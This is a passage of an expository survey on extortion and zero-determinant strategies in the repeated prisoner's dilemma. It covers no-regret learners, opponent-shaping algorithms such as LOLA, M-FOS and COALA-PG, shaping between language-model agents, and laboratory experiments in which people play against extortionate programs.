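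Several learners may need to coordinate their defence. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers one planner against two or more learners who randomise independently. Even if each learner has no swap regret, the planner may still be able to exploit the group. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this when all the learners use them, but it also shows that finding such a set of no-regret algorithms is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium among the learners, a problem for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method. This result concerns how hard it is to defend against a planner, so it does not answer the question that Deng and colleagues left open about the best attack.

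### Why extortion fails against a learner who compares moves

Y has only two moves in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that a no-regret Y is safe there. The game doesn't meet the general assumptions of Deng and colleagues, because defection always beats cooperation, but a direct proof takes only a few lines.

Whenever Y cooperated, he would have scored more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if X cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if X defected. With X's moves held fixed, he therefore loses at least 1 point each time he cooperates, so his total regret is at least as large as the number of times he cooperated. If his regret per round shrinks to zero, so must the share of rounds in which he cooperates. X gets at most 5 in those rounds and at most 1 in the others, so in the long run she can't average more than 1, whether she extorts or follows a more elaborate plan. For example, if Y's total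 regret after 10,000 rounds is 300, he has cooperated at most 300 times, and X's average is at most 1.12.

An extorted Y, by contrast, has high regret. When X extorts with χ = 3 and Y always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and he averages 1.91. Constant defection against the same moves would have earned him 3.55, so his regret is 1.64 a round. But if he had defected every time, X would have stopped cooperating and he would have averaged only 1. Regret is calculated with X's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the reactions that make extortion work.

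The same blind spot prevents cooperation on fair terms. If X plays tit-for-tat and both players always cooperate, Y's regret is 2 per round, higher than under extortion, so a no-regret Y ends up defecting against her too.

### Comparing whole strategies

Extortion works only if Y tries each strategy long enough for X to react and then compares the results, as the learners in the previous section did. A no-regret learner can also do this if he treats whole strategies as his actions. Suppose Y chooses between always cooperating and always defecting, and keeps each choice for a block of many rounds. The table shows the long-run average payoffs, with X's listed first, for three strategies that X might commit to.

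| | X always defects | X plays tit-for-tat | X extorts with χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y always cooperates** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| **Y always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Y's best response is now to cooperate against both tit-for-tat and extortion. X's Stackelberg value, which was 1 when the players chose single moves, is at least 3.73 in this larger game and approaches 4.33 as χ increases. An extortioner is therefore a Stackelberg leader who commits to a way of reacting rather than to a fixed move.

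Switching between blocks of cooperation and defection makes cooperation look worse for Y than it is, especially when the blocks are short. Suppose Y alternates between the two while X extorts with χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. When he starts to cooperate, X is still defecting because of the previous block, so he earns 0 in the first round. When he starts to defect, she may still be cooperating, and he can collect 5 once before she stops.

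| Rounds in each block | Y's average while cooperating | Y's average while defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 1.03 |

Against an extortioner at χ = 3, Y will on average conclude that defection is better if his blocks last five rounds or fewer, and that cooperation is better if they last six or more, though luck will often mislead him in blocks this short. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation looks better from four rounds, so only a narrow range of block lengths would teach Y to cooperate with a fair partner but not with this extortioner. At χ = 10, with the largest possible φ, Y sees an advantage in cooperating only if his blocks last at least 11 rounds, and even then the advantage is tiny. How much X can demand therefore depends on how long a delay Y can handle when connecting his actions with their consequences.

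## Artificial agents trained to steer other learners

In Deng and colleagues' example, X could plan by hand because she could calculate how Y would respond to every move. She can't do that if Y is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, but she can practise against many copies of Y and keep the strategies that work. Computer scientists call this opponent shaping, which means training an agent to account for how its actions change what other agents learn.

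### The training loop

Research on opponent shaping mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score. An ordinary agent, called a naive learner, treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. It is an adaptive player in Press and Dyson's sense. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting.

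Training a shaper takes a second loop around the first.

1. X meets a new Y, often with random parameters.
2. They play an inner game, for example 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
3. Y updates his parameters to raise his own score.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. X's outer reward is her total score over all these games.
5. The training program adjusts X's parameters to raise that total, and X starts again with another new Y.

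If X cooperates in the third game and this makes Y more cooperative in the tenth, the outer reward includes the benefit. A naive learner gets credit only for points within the same game, so its training doesn't account for how its moves affect what the other player learns.

### Looking one update ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work with a shortcut called LOLA. A naive X tries to improve her score against Y's current parameters, whereas a LOLA X tries to improve the score she would get after Y's next update, taking into account how her own parameters affect that update.

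Here is a small example with the usual payoffs. Y cooperates with probability y in every round. X cooperates with probability q after he has cooperated and never after he has defected. Their long-run averages are

X: 1 + 4y − qy − qy²

Y: 1 + 4qy − y − qy².

A naive X always lowers q, because both terms containing q reduce her score. Once q is below 1/4, Y does best by never cooperating, and both players end up scoring 1.

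Suppose X now uses LOLA, with q = 0.5 and y = 0.1. Raising q by 0.01 immediately lowers her score by 0.0011 a round. It also increases the rate at which Y's score rises with y, from 0.90 to about 0.94. If Y's step is a tenth of that rate, his next y will be 0.0038 higher than otherwise, which raises X's score by 0.013. This gain is about twelve times the loss, so she raises q. LOLA calculates the gain by differentiating through Y's update, which means working out how a small change in her parameters would change his.

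But X looks only one update ahead. When Y already cooperates most of the time, rewarding him lowers X's payoff more and changes his next step less, so she lowers q again. If both players take steps of a tenth of their slopes, q and y circle for a while and then settle near q = 0.35 and y = 0.58, where X averages 3.0 and Y 1.1. X would do better to hold q at 0.5, because Y would then learn to cooperate every time, and X would average 4 and Y 1.5.

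### The scores

Foerster and colleagues and most of their successors use evenly spaced payoffs. In the next table T, R, P and S are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so a player's score equals their surplus. (Some of the papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which doesn't change the game.) An extortioner's score can approach but not exceed 1.5. At that limit Y always cooperates, X cooperates half the time, and Y averages 0.

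| X | Y | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A LOLA agent scores higher than a naive learner it plays against, but the naive learner still does far better than it would against another naive learner. Two LOLA agents cooperate with each other, and in 81% of runs they learned to play tit-for-tat.

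*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, which uses the full training loop, with 100 updates by Y, and doesn't need to differentiate through his learning rule. M-FOS scored 1.49 against a naive learner, almost exactly the extortioner's limit. But the naive learner averaged −0.14, which is below the payoff for mutual defection, and an extortionate strategy can't push Y that low in this game. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until Y cooperates, then alternates between a rule that resembles extortion and plain defection, so that Y's cooperation rises and falls. It profits from the delay before he adjusts, as the planner did against Deng and colleagues' mean-based learner.

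Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover ZD extortion. Their best evidence comes from a Y who sees X's next policy and immediately plays his best response to it. Against this Y, M-FOS averaged 1.29, and the possible pairs of scores lay close to a straight line that favoured X. An extortioner with χ = 3 would get almost the same score from a Y who always cooperates. M-FOS therefore seems to use extortion against a Y who responds fully and at once, but a slow learner can lose even more.

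In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained shapers against naive learners but limited each shaper to a fixed memory-one rule, so it couldn't switch rules partway through. They repeated this 64 times and looked for the extortionate strategy closest to each learned rule. The learned rules fitted the extortion formula well, unlike random rules.

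The result against LOLA is less secure. Foerster and colleagues had already tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that looked one level further ahead, and both players did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. They suggested that a global search might succeed. M-FOS did exploit LOLA, but only when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. With their other training method, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, 0.97 and 0.98. The paper's main results use the better of the two methods for each pairing.

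### Learning from batches of games

Lu and colleagues calculated the scores in these small games exactly. In most applications, an agent has to estimate them from play, and Y usually learns from a batch of games at once. If the batch has 16 games, one of X's moves has only a sixteenth of the influence on Y's update, but that update affects all 16 of the next games.

Meulemans and colleagues showed that the M-FOS training rule gives X's score in the current game too much weight relative to her scores in later games, and that the error grows with batch size. They derived a corrected rule, COALA-PG, and tested both rules on a series of 20 ten-round games with batches of 16. X defected from the beginning when trained with M-FOS, but with COALA-PG she taught naive learners to cooperate in the early games and exploited them towards the end.

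The researchers also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a game with more steps. Two players on a small grid collect apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather leave the cleaning to the other, and can "zap" the other to freeze them for five time steps. Naive learners who met a COALA-PG agent did more of the cleaning and zapped less. They were exploited in that they did the larger share of the work, but they still earned more than naive learners who faced the other methods. Two COALA-PG agents zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly.

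### When two shapers meet

Two committed extortioners get only the mutual-defection payoff, but trained shapers can escape from this because their rules keep changing.

Suppose X and Y both play the χ = 3 rule (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) with the usual payoffs, and are stuck in mutual defection. If Y cooperates once, this may start a short run in which they take turns cooperating. On average, Y scores 1.6 points more than if both had kept defecting, and X scores 4.9 more. If X cooperated first instead, she would gain the 1.6 points. Each player gains more when the other cooperates first, but both can raise their own scores by cooperating more.

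Chen and Zinger's theorem explains why two extortioners start moving towards cooperation. It may no longer apply once training has changed their rules, so experiments have to show where the players end up.

In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, two shapers who had first learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. Shapers who trained only with other shapers ended up in mutual defection, because they never saw how a learner responds to being rewarded. In a mixed group, training with naive learners led shapers to stop always defecting, and training with other shapers led them to stop extorting. Even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate in the mixed group. Lu and colleagues had used a similar remedy, training M-FOS agents only with naive learners at first and then gradually replacing the naive learners with other M-FOS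 agents.

This also helps explain why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. Each assumes that the other is about to take one naive learning step. Because the step is small, the predicted opponent remains similar to the real one, which is also a shaper and doesn't give way easily. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA look 20 steps ahead, the predicted opponent became compliant over those steps, and each agent learned to extort it. The real opponent wasn't compliant, so both agents got low scores. They did better when the training also rewarded them for responding to each other's current behaviour.

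Even with one step of look-ahead, the mistake can cause large losses. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 1, and both get −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents averaged about −86 because each kept going straight to make the other swerve. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) had identified a similar problem. According to *LOQA* (2024), the 2018 method mixes LOLA with a more stable variant, while COLA tries to remove the false assumption that the opponent is naive.

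So cooperation between shapers depends on how they are trained. Each must have learned that it can influence others and must still respond to their influence.

### Adapting within a single game

In the work described so far, Y learns by changing his parameters between games. A neural network that has played against many kinds of opponents can also adapt during a game without changing its parameters, by inferring its opponent's type from the moves so far. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shaping works on such a player. The games lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

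One agent first trained against random memory-one strategies and learned to identify its opponent and switch to a good response within the game. A second agent then trained against the first, whose parameters were frozen, and learned to exploit it. With one training method, the exploiter averaged about 0.9, which was less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation but more than its opponent got. With another method it averaged about 1.25, though its play was irregular and didn't look much like extortion.

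When Weis and colleagues trained two exploiters against each other, both moved towards cooperation. They kept cooperating with the first method, but with the second, some pairs later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

These separate stages turned out to be unnecessary. Agents that played half their games against random strategies and half against other learners learned to cooperate with the other learners. The agents defected when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies or told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't shape how it adapts. Here the ability to adapt made the agents exploitable, and they cooperated because both had it.

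### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the method to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its moves by producing a single letter. In each trial they played five games of 20 rounds, with five such series running in parallel. Y updated its parameters after every game and saw only the game's description and the last round. X updated its parameters after the whole trial and also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far.

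| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to X for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma scores fit payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with which an extortioner could score at most 3.67. The shaper scored more than that, and the learner scored a tenth of what it could have scored by always defecting. The scores imply that the learner cooperated in almost every round, while the shaper cooperated in only about 3% of them. During training, the shaper had first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time to keep the learner cooperating, and finally let it decline gradually.

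One possible reason Y failed to react is that a learner who almost never defects has almost no chance to find out that defecting scores higher. The scores come from 100 games that each pair played after training, so they don't show whether Y would eventually have recovered if he had kept learning.

Matching pennies also suggests that Y was an easy target. X wins if the two coins match and Y wins if they differ, so Y could have guaranteed himself an average of 0 by tossing his coin. Instead he lost nearly every round, which a no-regret learner can't keep doing. X also needs a memory of earlier games to do this well in matching pennies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found that a shaper with such a memory won 0.9 per round from a naive learner, while one that remembered only the last round won almost nothing.

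The last two rows of the table show that shaping can help both players. In the stag hunt, both do best if they hunt a stag together, but either can play safe by hunting a hare alone. Two naive learners mostly hunted hares, but the shaper led its partner to hunt the stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, only X's payoff for mutual cooperation was higher than usual, and she taught an ordinary selfish Y to cooperate. The training method was the same as in the exploitative cases, so X's payoffs determined whether Y gained or lost.

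### What a shaper needs

LOLA requires access to Y's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested what happens without it in the Coin Game, where two players pick up red and blue coins on a 3×3 grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Pairs of LOLA agents that had access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from play, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected when players take every coin they can.

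M-FOS doesn't need Y's learning rule, but in the matrix games it received his complete policy before each update. In the Coin Game it observed only his moves, and it still scored 44 while a naive learner scored −25. The later methods also use only observed play.

X still has to train against the right kind of learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested opponents that initially cooperated with probabilities of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against each. But they trained a new shaper for each opponent, so this doesn't show that a shaper can steer a learner it wasn't trained against.

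The practice also takes a very large number of games. Meulemans and colleagues' settings for shaping naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma imply about 123 million ten-round games. Weis and colleagues' main method used 800,000 games of 100 rounds for each agent, including an initial 200,000 in which the agent learned by watching random strategies play each other. In both cases, X could make mistakes against opponents who would never remember them. If she faces a single Y whom she can't copy or restart, she has to do most of this practice in a simulation, and the quality of her plan will depend on how accurately the simulation models his learning.

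## How people respond to extortionate programs

The learners in the previous sections were algorithms built to raise their own scores. People also learn from what they earn, but they may dislike unequal shares, wonder who they are playing against, or hope to change that player's behaviour. An extortioner may therefore earn less from a person than the theory predicts. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play against ZD programs. The first two experiments produced opposite results on whether extortion is profitable.

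### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

Hilbe and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in late 2013 with 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a program for the usual payoffs, at 10 cents a point. The researchers did not tell the students whether the opponent was a person or a computer, or how long the game would last.

Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5 in each pair. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and the generous ones by cooperating. The table gives each program's average per round in cents.

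| Program | Students | Average if the student always cooperates | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 16 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Extortionate, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 16 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortionate programs outscored every student they faced, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate programs in only 34.2%. The greediest program earned the least, though it would have earned the most if the students had always cooperated. Students also earned more against the generous programs. Excluding the €10 that everyone got for turning up, they averaged about 13 cents a round against the stronger extortioner and 28 cents against the more generous program.

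Financial incentives don't explain the difference in cooperation, because the two kinds of program reward cooperation about equally, as the earlier comparison at χ = 3 showed. With χ = 1.5, students had slightly more to gain by cooperating with the extortionate programs. Always cooperating would have earned a student 15.4 cents a round more than always defecting under extortion, and 14.3 cents more under generosity.

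Students' rate of cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs it rose only from 30% to 40%, an increase that may have been due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did. Of the 30 students playing against generous programs, one never cooperated in those rounds, and more than 63% always did.

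### What refusal cost, and whom

Students who refused to cooperate with an extortionate program lost money but made the program lose more. When χ was 3, the program lost about 2.6 cents for every cent they gave up. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment and note that the ratio is close to those in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

When a student cooperates in ten percentage points fewer rounds, the program's rule implies that the student loses about 0.9 cents and the program about 2.7, a ratio of 3. The measured losses were 1.1 and 2.9 cents. Their ratio is lower mainly because refusing to cooperate cost the students slightly more than the rule implies; if they had lost 0.97 cents, the ratio would have been 3. The measurement comes from only 16 matches against a program that moves partly at random, so chance could explain such a small difference.

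This kind of punishment would be hard to show in a match between two people, because researchers need to know the opponent's strategy to tell whether defecting lowers a player's payoff. For example, defecting is just the best response to someone who always defects.

But the students may not have meant to punish anyone. They might simply have had too little time to learn that cooperation paid. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complex and students did learn to cooperate with them. More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions. With a generous program, unlike with an extortioner, the student who earned the most also got an equal share. (*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* later compared the students' choices with the predictions of selfish learning.)

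A simpler explanation does not require students to notice that they were getting a bad deal. They cooperated 81.1% of the time if the opponent had cooperated in the previous round, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Someone who cooperated at exactly these rates against every program would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones. The actual rates were 34% and 68%, so most of the difference between the two kinds of program could come from students' tendency to copy the opponent's last move.

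This calculation isn't an independent test, since the two rates come from the same matches and average over people who may have played quite differently. The habit could come from a concern for fairness, but it makes extortion unprofitable even if nobody recognises the extortion. To reach full cooperation with an extortioner, people must keep cooperating after it defects, and these students rarely did.

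### Five hundred rounds against a known program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) changed the first experiment by letting some students play for much longer and telling some that their opponent was a computer. The 256 students, at Zhejiang University in China, played against either the extortionate or the generous program. Both programs used χ = 3 and the same probabilities as before.

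Half of the students played at least 60 rounds and the other half at least 500. After that minimum, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, so students couldn't know which round was the last and defect for that reason. The researchers told half of the students that they would play "a fixed computer program" and the rest only that they would play a fixed opponent. Each combination of length, information and program had 32 students, and all of them had pen and paper to record the moves.

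| Rounds | Told about the computer | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |

The last row repeats the German result in a different country, so the disagreement between the two experiments isn't due to differences between the students. Extortion outscored generosity only in the first row, where the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous program 2.26. Given the lines that the two programs enforce, the students would have averaged about 1.65 against extortion and 2.75 against generosity.

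In these long games, in which students knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated about equally often with both programs, 68% of the time with the extortioner and 65% with the generous program. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When players cooperate equally often with both programs, the extortioner earns more, because a generous program bears most of the loss whenever a player defects.

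The extortioner's advantage over fair play was smaller. If Y cooperates at random in two thirds of the rounds, an extortioner with χ = 3 averages exactly 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The students cooperated at close to this rate, and the program averaged 2.94. Half of the 32 extortionate programs averaged more than 3 over the whole game, while none of the generous ones did. The extortioners' overall average was clearly above 3 only in the last 60 rounds, when it was 3.13, still well below the 3.73 they would get from a student who always cooperated.

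### Time, fairness and machines

Wang and colleagues argue that students needed time to learn. The extortioner's moves are partly random, so someone who tries small changes may need a few hundred rounds to tell whether a change has helped. But a lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because students who didn't know they were playing a computer cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds, which made extortion less profitable.

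Game length also seems to matter for reasons other than practice. Students in the long games played the first 60 rounds differently from students in the short games, even though they had not yet gained any extra experience. Wang and colleagues suggest that expecting more rounds may have contributed to the difference.

Another explanation is that people expect less fairness from a machine and resent it less when it takes more than its share. Students who knew they were playing a computer were indeed more likely to cooperate after it had defected, which someone who only reciprocates will not do often enough.

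However, the message about the computer also told students that the program was fixed, so defecting could not make it switch to fair play. Someone who thinks the opponent is another student can hope that defecting will make that student less greedy. As the earlier calculation showed, a player can recover the points lost in a long refusal if the extortioner then switches to fair play and enough rounds remain. Refusing is therefore a better gamble in a game of 500 rounds than in one of 60, which fits the decline in cooperation during the long games against an unidentified opponent.

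The experiment can't separate these two effects of the message. Researchers could separate them by telling people that they face a person who has committed to a fixed rule. If people still refused, resentment would be the better explanation, and if they gave in, loss of hope would be. Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond to a person with a fixed strategy as they do to a computer, but don't answer the question.

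People may also be less willing to give in to an extortionate program if its winnings go to a person or a company. Neither paper mentions anyone who received what the programs earned. A student who knew the opponent was a computer had no one to punish by defecting and made no one richer by giving in.

Telling people that they are playing a machine doesn't generally make them more cooperative. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) cites work by Sandoval and colleagues in which people cooperated less with bots than with humans, though they reciprocated cooperation to the same extent. This is compatible with the Chinese result if people feel less obligation to machines of any kind. They may then pay more attention to their own earnings, which favour cooperation with an extortioner but can favour defection against other programs.

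People don't simply maximise what they earn from a program. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), people played with a partner that followed a simple fixed strategy and was either a bot or supposedly a person. They cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that moved at random, even though neither would have punished them for defecting. The difference grew over the rounds.

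### A friendly face

If people refuse because of what they think of the opponent, an extortioner might do better by appearing friendly. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020), 321 people recruited online played 20 rounds for tickets in a $30 lottery. They believed they were playing other participants, but their opponents were the same extortionate and generous programs with χ = 3. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, each 2 points higher than in the usual game.

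An animated face showed the opponent's reaction after each round. One set of reactions included joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the opponent exploited the participant. The other included regret after mutual cooperation, as a missed chance to exploit the participant, and joy after the opponent did so. In both sets, the face showed anger when the participant exploited the opponent.

People cooperated more with the generous program when it showed the friendlier emotional reactions. The reactions made no detectable difference to cooperation with the extortionate program. People rated the generous program's emotions as more genuine (4.9 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), so they may not have believed the extortionate program's displays of regret when it then kept playing as before.

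The evidence that a program's face matters less when the program is extortionate is weaker than it looks. The standard test for such a difference just missed significance (p = 0.068). The researchers then tested whether cooperation was highest with the friendly generous program, and the result was very clear. But people cooperated much more with the generous program whatever its face, which alone would help produce that result. The program's strategy mattered much more than its face, and 20 rounds gave people little time to learn that cooperating with an extortioner increases their own payoff.

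### Projecting the long run

*Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* (Pulcu, 2024) estimates by calculation what would happen in much longer interactions, using data from an earlier experiment in which 50 people played an ultimatum game with two computer opponents. Each person played 120 rounds against each computer. In each round, the person chose one of two ways to split some money, and the computer accepted or rejected the split. One computer was programmed mostly to favor a larger share for itself, and the other was also programmed to disfavor unequal splits.

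Pulcu recast these games as two-move games like the prisoner's dilemma. The person counted as cooperating when they chose the split the computer was more likely to accept, and the computer counted as cooperating when it accepted. He then calculated how often each player cooperated after each outcome and what both would earn if they kept to those rates forever. The selfish computer would have earned more than the person in 70% of the pairings, and the other computer would have done so in 14%.

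The paper calls falling behind in this projection a risk of "extinction", but nobody in the experiment went extinct or played on until the rates settled. The projection also assumes that people would never change their behaviour, although a long game is meant to let them learn. The average long-run scores of people and computers didn't differ significantly. Pulcu looked for a true ZD strategy in all 100 pairings and found none. The study suggests that people make concessions to a selfish opponent whose preferences they have learned, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to ZD extortion.

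### The power to replace a partner

The programs so far could punish people only by not cooperating. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), people played each other rather than programs, and some could also dismiss their partners. In each group, one "double player" played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players", who didn't play with each other. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could swap one of the active single players for the waiting one. Everyone knew these rules and saw all the moves.

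In the ordinary game, single players can secure 10 cents a round by always defecting. If the double player can dismiss them, they may get nothing, so they have reason to accept worse terms.

The double players could replace single players, and did so mostly to those who defected. They replaced 51% of the single players who had cooperated in half of their rounds or fewer, and 17% of the others. They also tended to dismiss whichever of their two partners had cooperated less. Many dismissed players said in the questionnaires that they regretted their early moves.

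Hilbe and colleagues classed double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners and the more cooperative of their two partners earned more than the other. By this test, 13 of the 29 double players who could replace partners were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who couldn't.

| Double players who could replace partners | Their rate of cooperation | Partners' rate of cooperation | Their average (cents) | Partners' average (cents) |
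|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 extortioners | 37% | 59% | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| 16 others | 52% | 52% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The extortioners earned 17.1 cents more than they would have under mutual defection, and their partners earned 6.1 cents more, a ratio of 2.8. This is almost as unequal as with the χ = 3 program, but the extortioners made far more money than that program did with the German students. The two sides together earned 43.2 cents per game and round with an extortioner, only slightly less than the 44.2 cents without one, so the extortioners gained mainly by taking a larger share.

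Their play differed from a fixed ZD rule. They returned a partner's cooperation 43% of the time, but they cooperated in 20% of the rounds after a partner had defected, which an extortionate program never does. They also cooperated less as each ten-round block went on, from 44% of the time in the first five rounds to 30% in the last five. Their partners, who could soon lose their places, did not respond by cooperating significantly less.

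The comparison in the table has a weakness, because players chose whether to extort and their classification depended on how their partners behaved. Some may have taken more because they had compliant partners. The difference between the two treatments, 13 of 29 against one of 17, is better evidence because it compares groups with and without the power to replace. Still, 16 of the 29 players with this power did not become extortioners by this test.

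### A bonus for being ahead

A player may also refuse to give way because someone else rewards her for winning. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 51 pairs of students play 49 rounds for the same payoffs in cents. In 18 pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and both knew which player it was. In another 18, either player could win the bonus. The remaining 15 had no bonus.

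| Bonus for being 10% ahead | Rounds in which a player cooperated | Rounds of mutual defection | Average earnings before the bonus (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 24% | 23.1 |
| For one named player | 35% | 46% | 18.9 |
| For either player | 35% | 45% | 19.0 |

The bonus was large relative to earnings from the game, which averaged only a little over €9 across all 49 rounds for the players who competed for it. Ten of the 18 named players won it. Partners of players who behaved like extortioners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more willing to return cooperation as the game went on, and those who were the only ones eligible for the bonus mostly became less willing. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than players who behaved generously in the pairs without one, but the bonus raised their earnings well above those of the generous players.

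This behaviour fits the standoff that Press and Dyson described. While both players defect, an ordinary extortioner can improve her score by accepting an equal split. Here an equal split would cost her the €10 bonus, so she has a reason to hold out, which gives her some of the commitment that a program has by design.

It is less certain that these players were extortionate. Becks and Milinski tested only pairs in which one player had finished at least 10% ahead and the other had not earned less in the ten-round block in which they cooperated most. They then checked whether the partner's earnings rose with cooperation and the leader's rose faster, so the selection made a positive result more likely. Becks and Milinski themselves say that the behaviour is not extortion in the strict sense.

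The students still disliked playing with extortioners. When asked whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"), they gave generous players an average of 2.0 and extortioners with a named bonus an average of 5.1. The extortioners gave their partners an average of 2.75. If people could choose their partners, extortioners might soon have trouble finding any.

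### Extortion that partners can check

D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied whether people would try to extort each other without a bonus or the power to dismiss anyone. They used a simultaneous trust game in which only one player, X, can gain from exploitation. X never loses by defecting. The other player, Y, does best to cooperate if X cooperates more than a quarter of the time, and to defect otherwise. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 4. X can extort Y by cooperating just often enough to keep Y cooperating.

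The players met a new partner in every round. In one treatment, Y first saw how often X had cooperated in all earlier rounds. In the other, Y saw only X's last move. This difference determines whether extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose X cooperates three times in four at random. Y's best response is always to cooperate, even after seeing a defection. But if Y does that, X will do better by always defecting, and if Y sees only X's last move, Y can't tell a player who defects a quarter of the time from one who always does. If Y sees X's whole record, Y can insist on a minimum rate of cooperation, and X then loses by falling below it.

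In one version of the experiment, the players chose their moves round by round. In another, they submitted a rule for a computer to follow. When Y saw the record, 10 of the 29 X players averaged more than 4 by choosing round by round, and 17 did by submitting a rule. When Y saw only the last move, none of the 27 X players averaged more than 4, though many tried. When players submitted rules and Y saw the record, about half of the X players chose to cooperate 75% of the time.

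Y players were quite tolerant when they could see the record. Among those whose choices fitted a clear minimum, nobody insisted on full cooperation. The most common minimum was 50%, and about a fifth accepted 25%, which gave X nearly all the gains from cooperation. In ultimatum games, by comparison, rarely more than 10% of people accept the worst offers. Perhaps a low rate of cooperation seems less insulting than an unequal split of money. These players also had little to gain from punishing an X they would probably not meet in the next round.

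The experiment shows that many people will seek more than an equal share, and that they get it when the other side can check that they are keeping to their terms. It doesn't show that people can find Press and Dyson's strategies for themselves, because this form of extortion is simpler than a ZD strategy. X ignores what Y does and only has to keep up an average.

### When people give in

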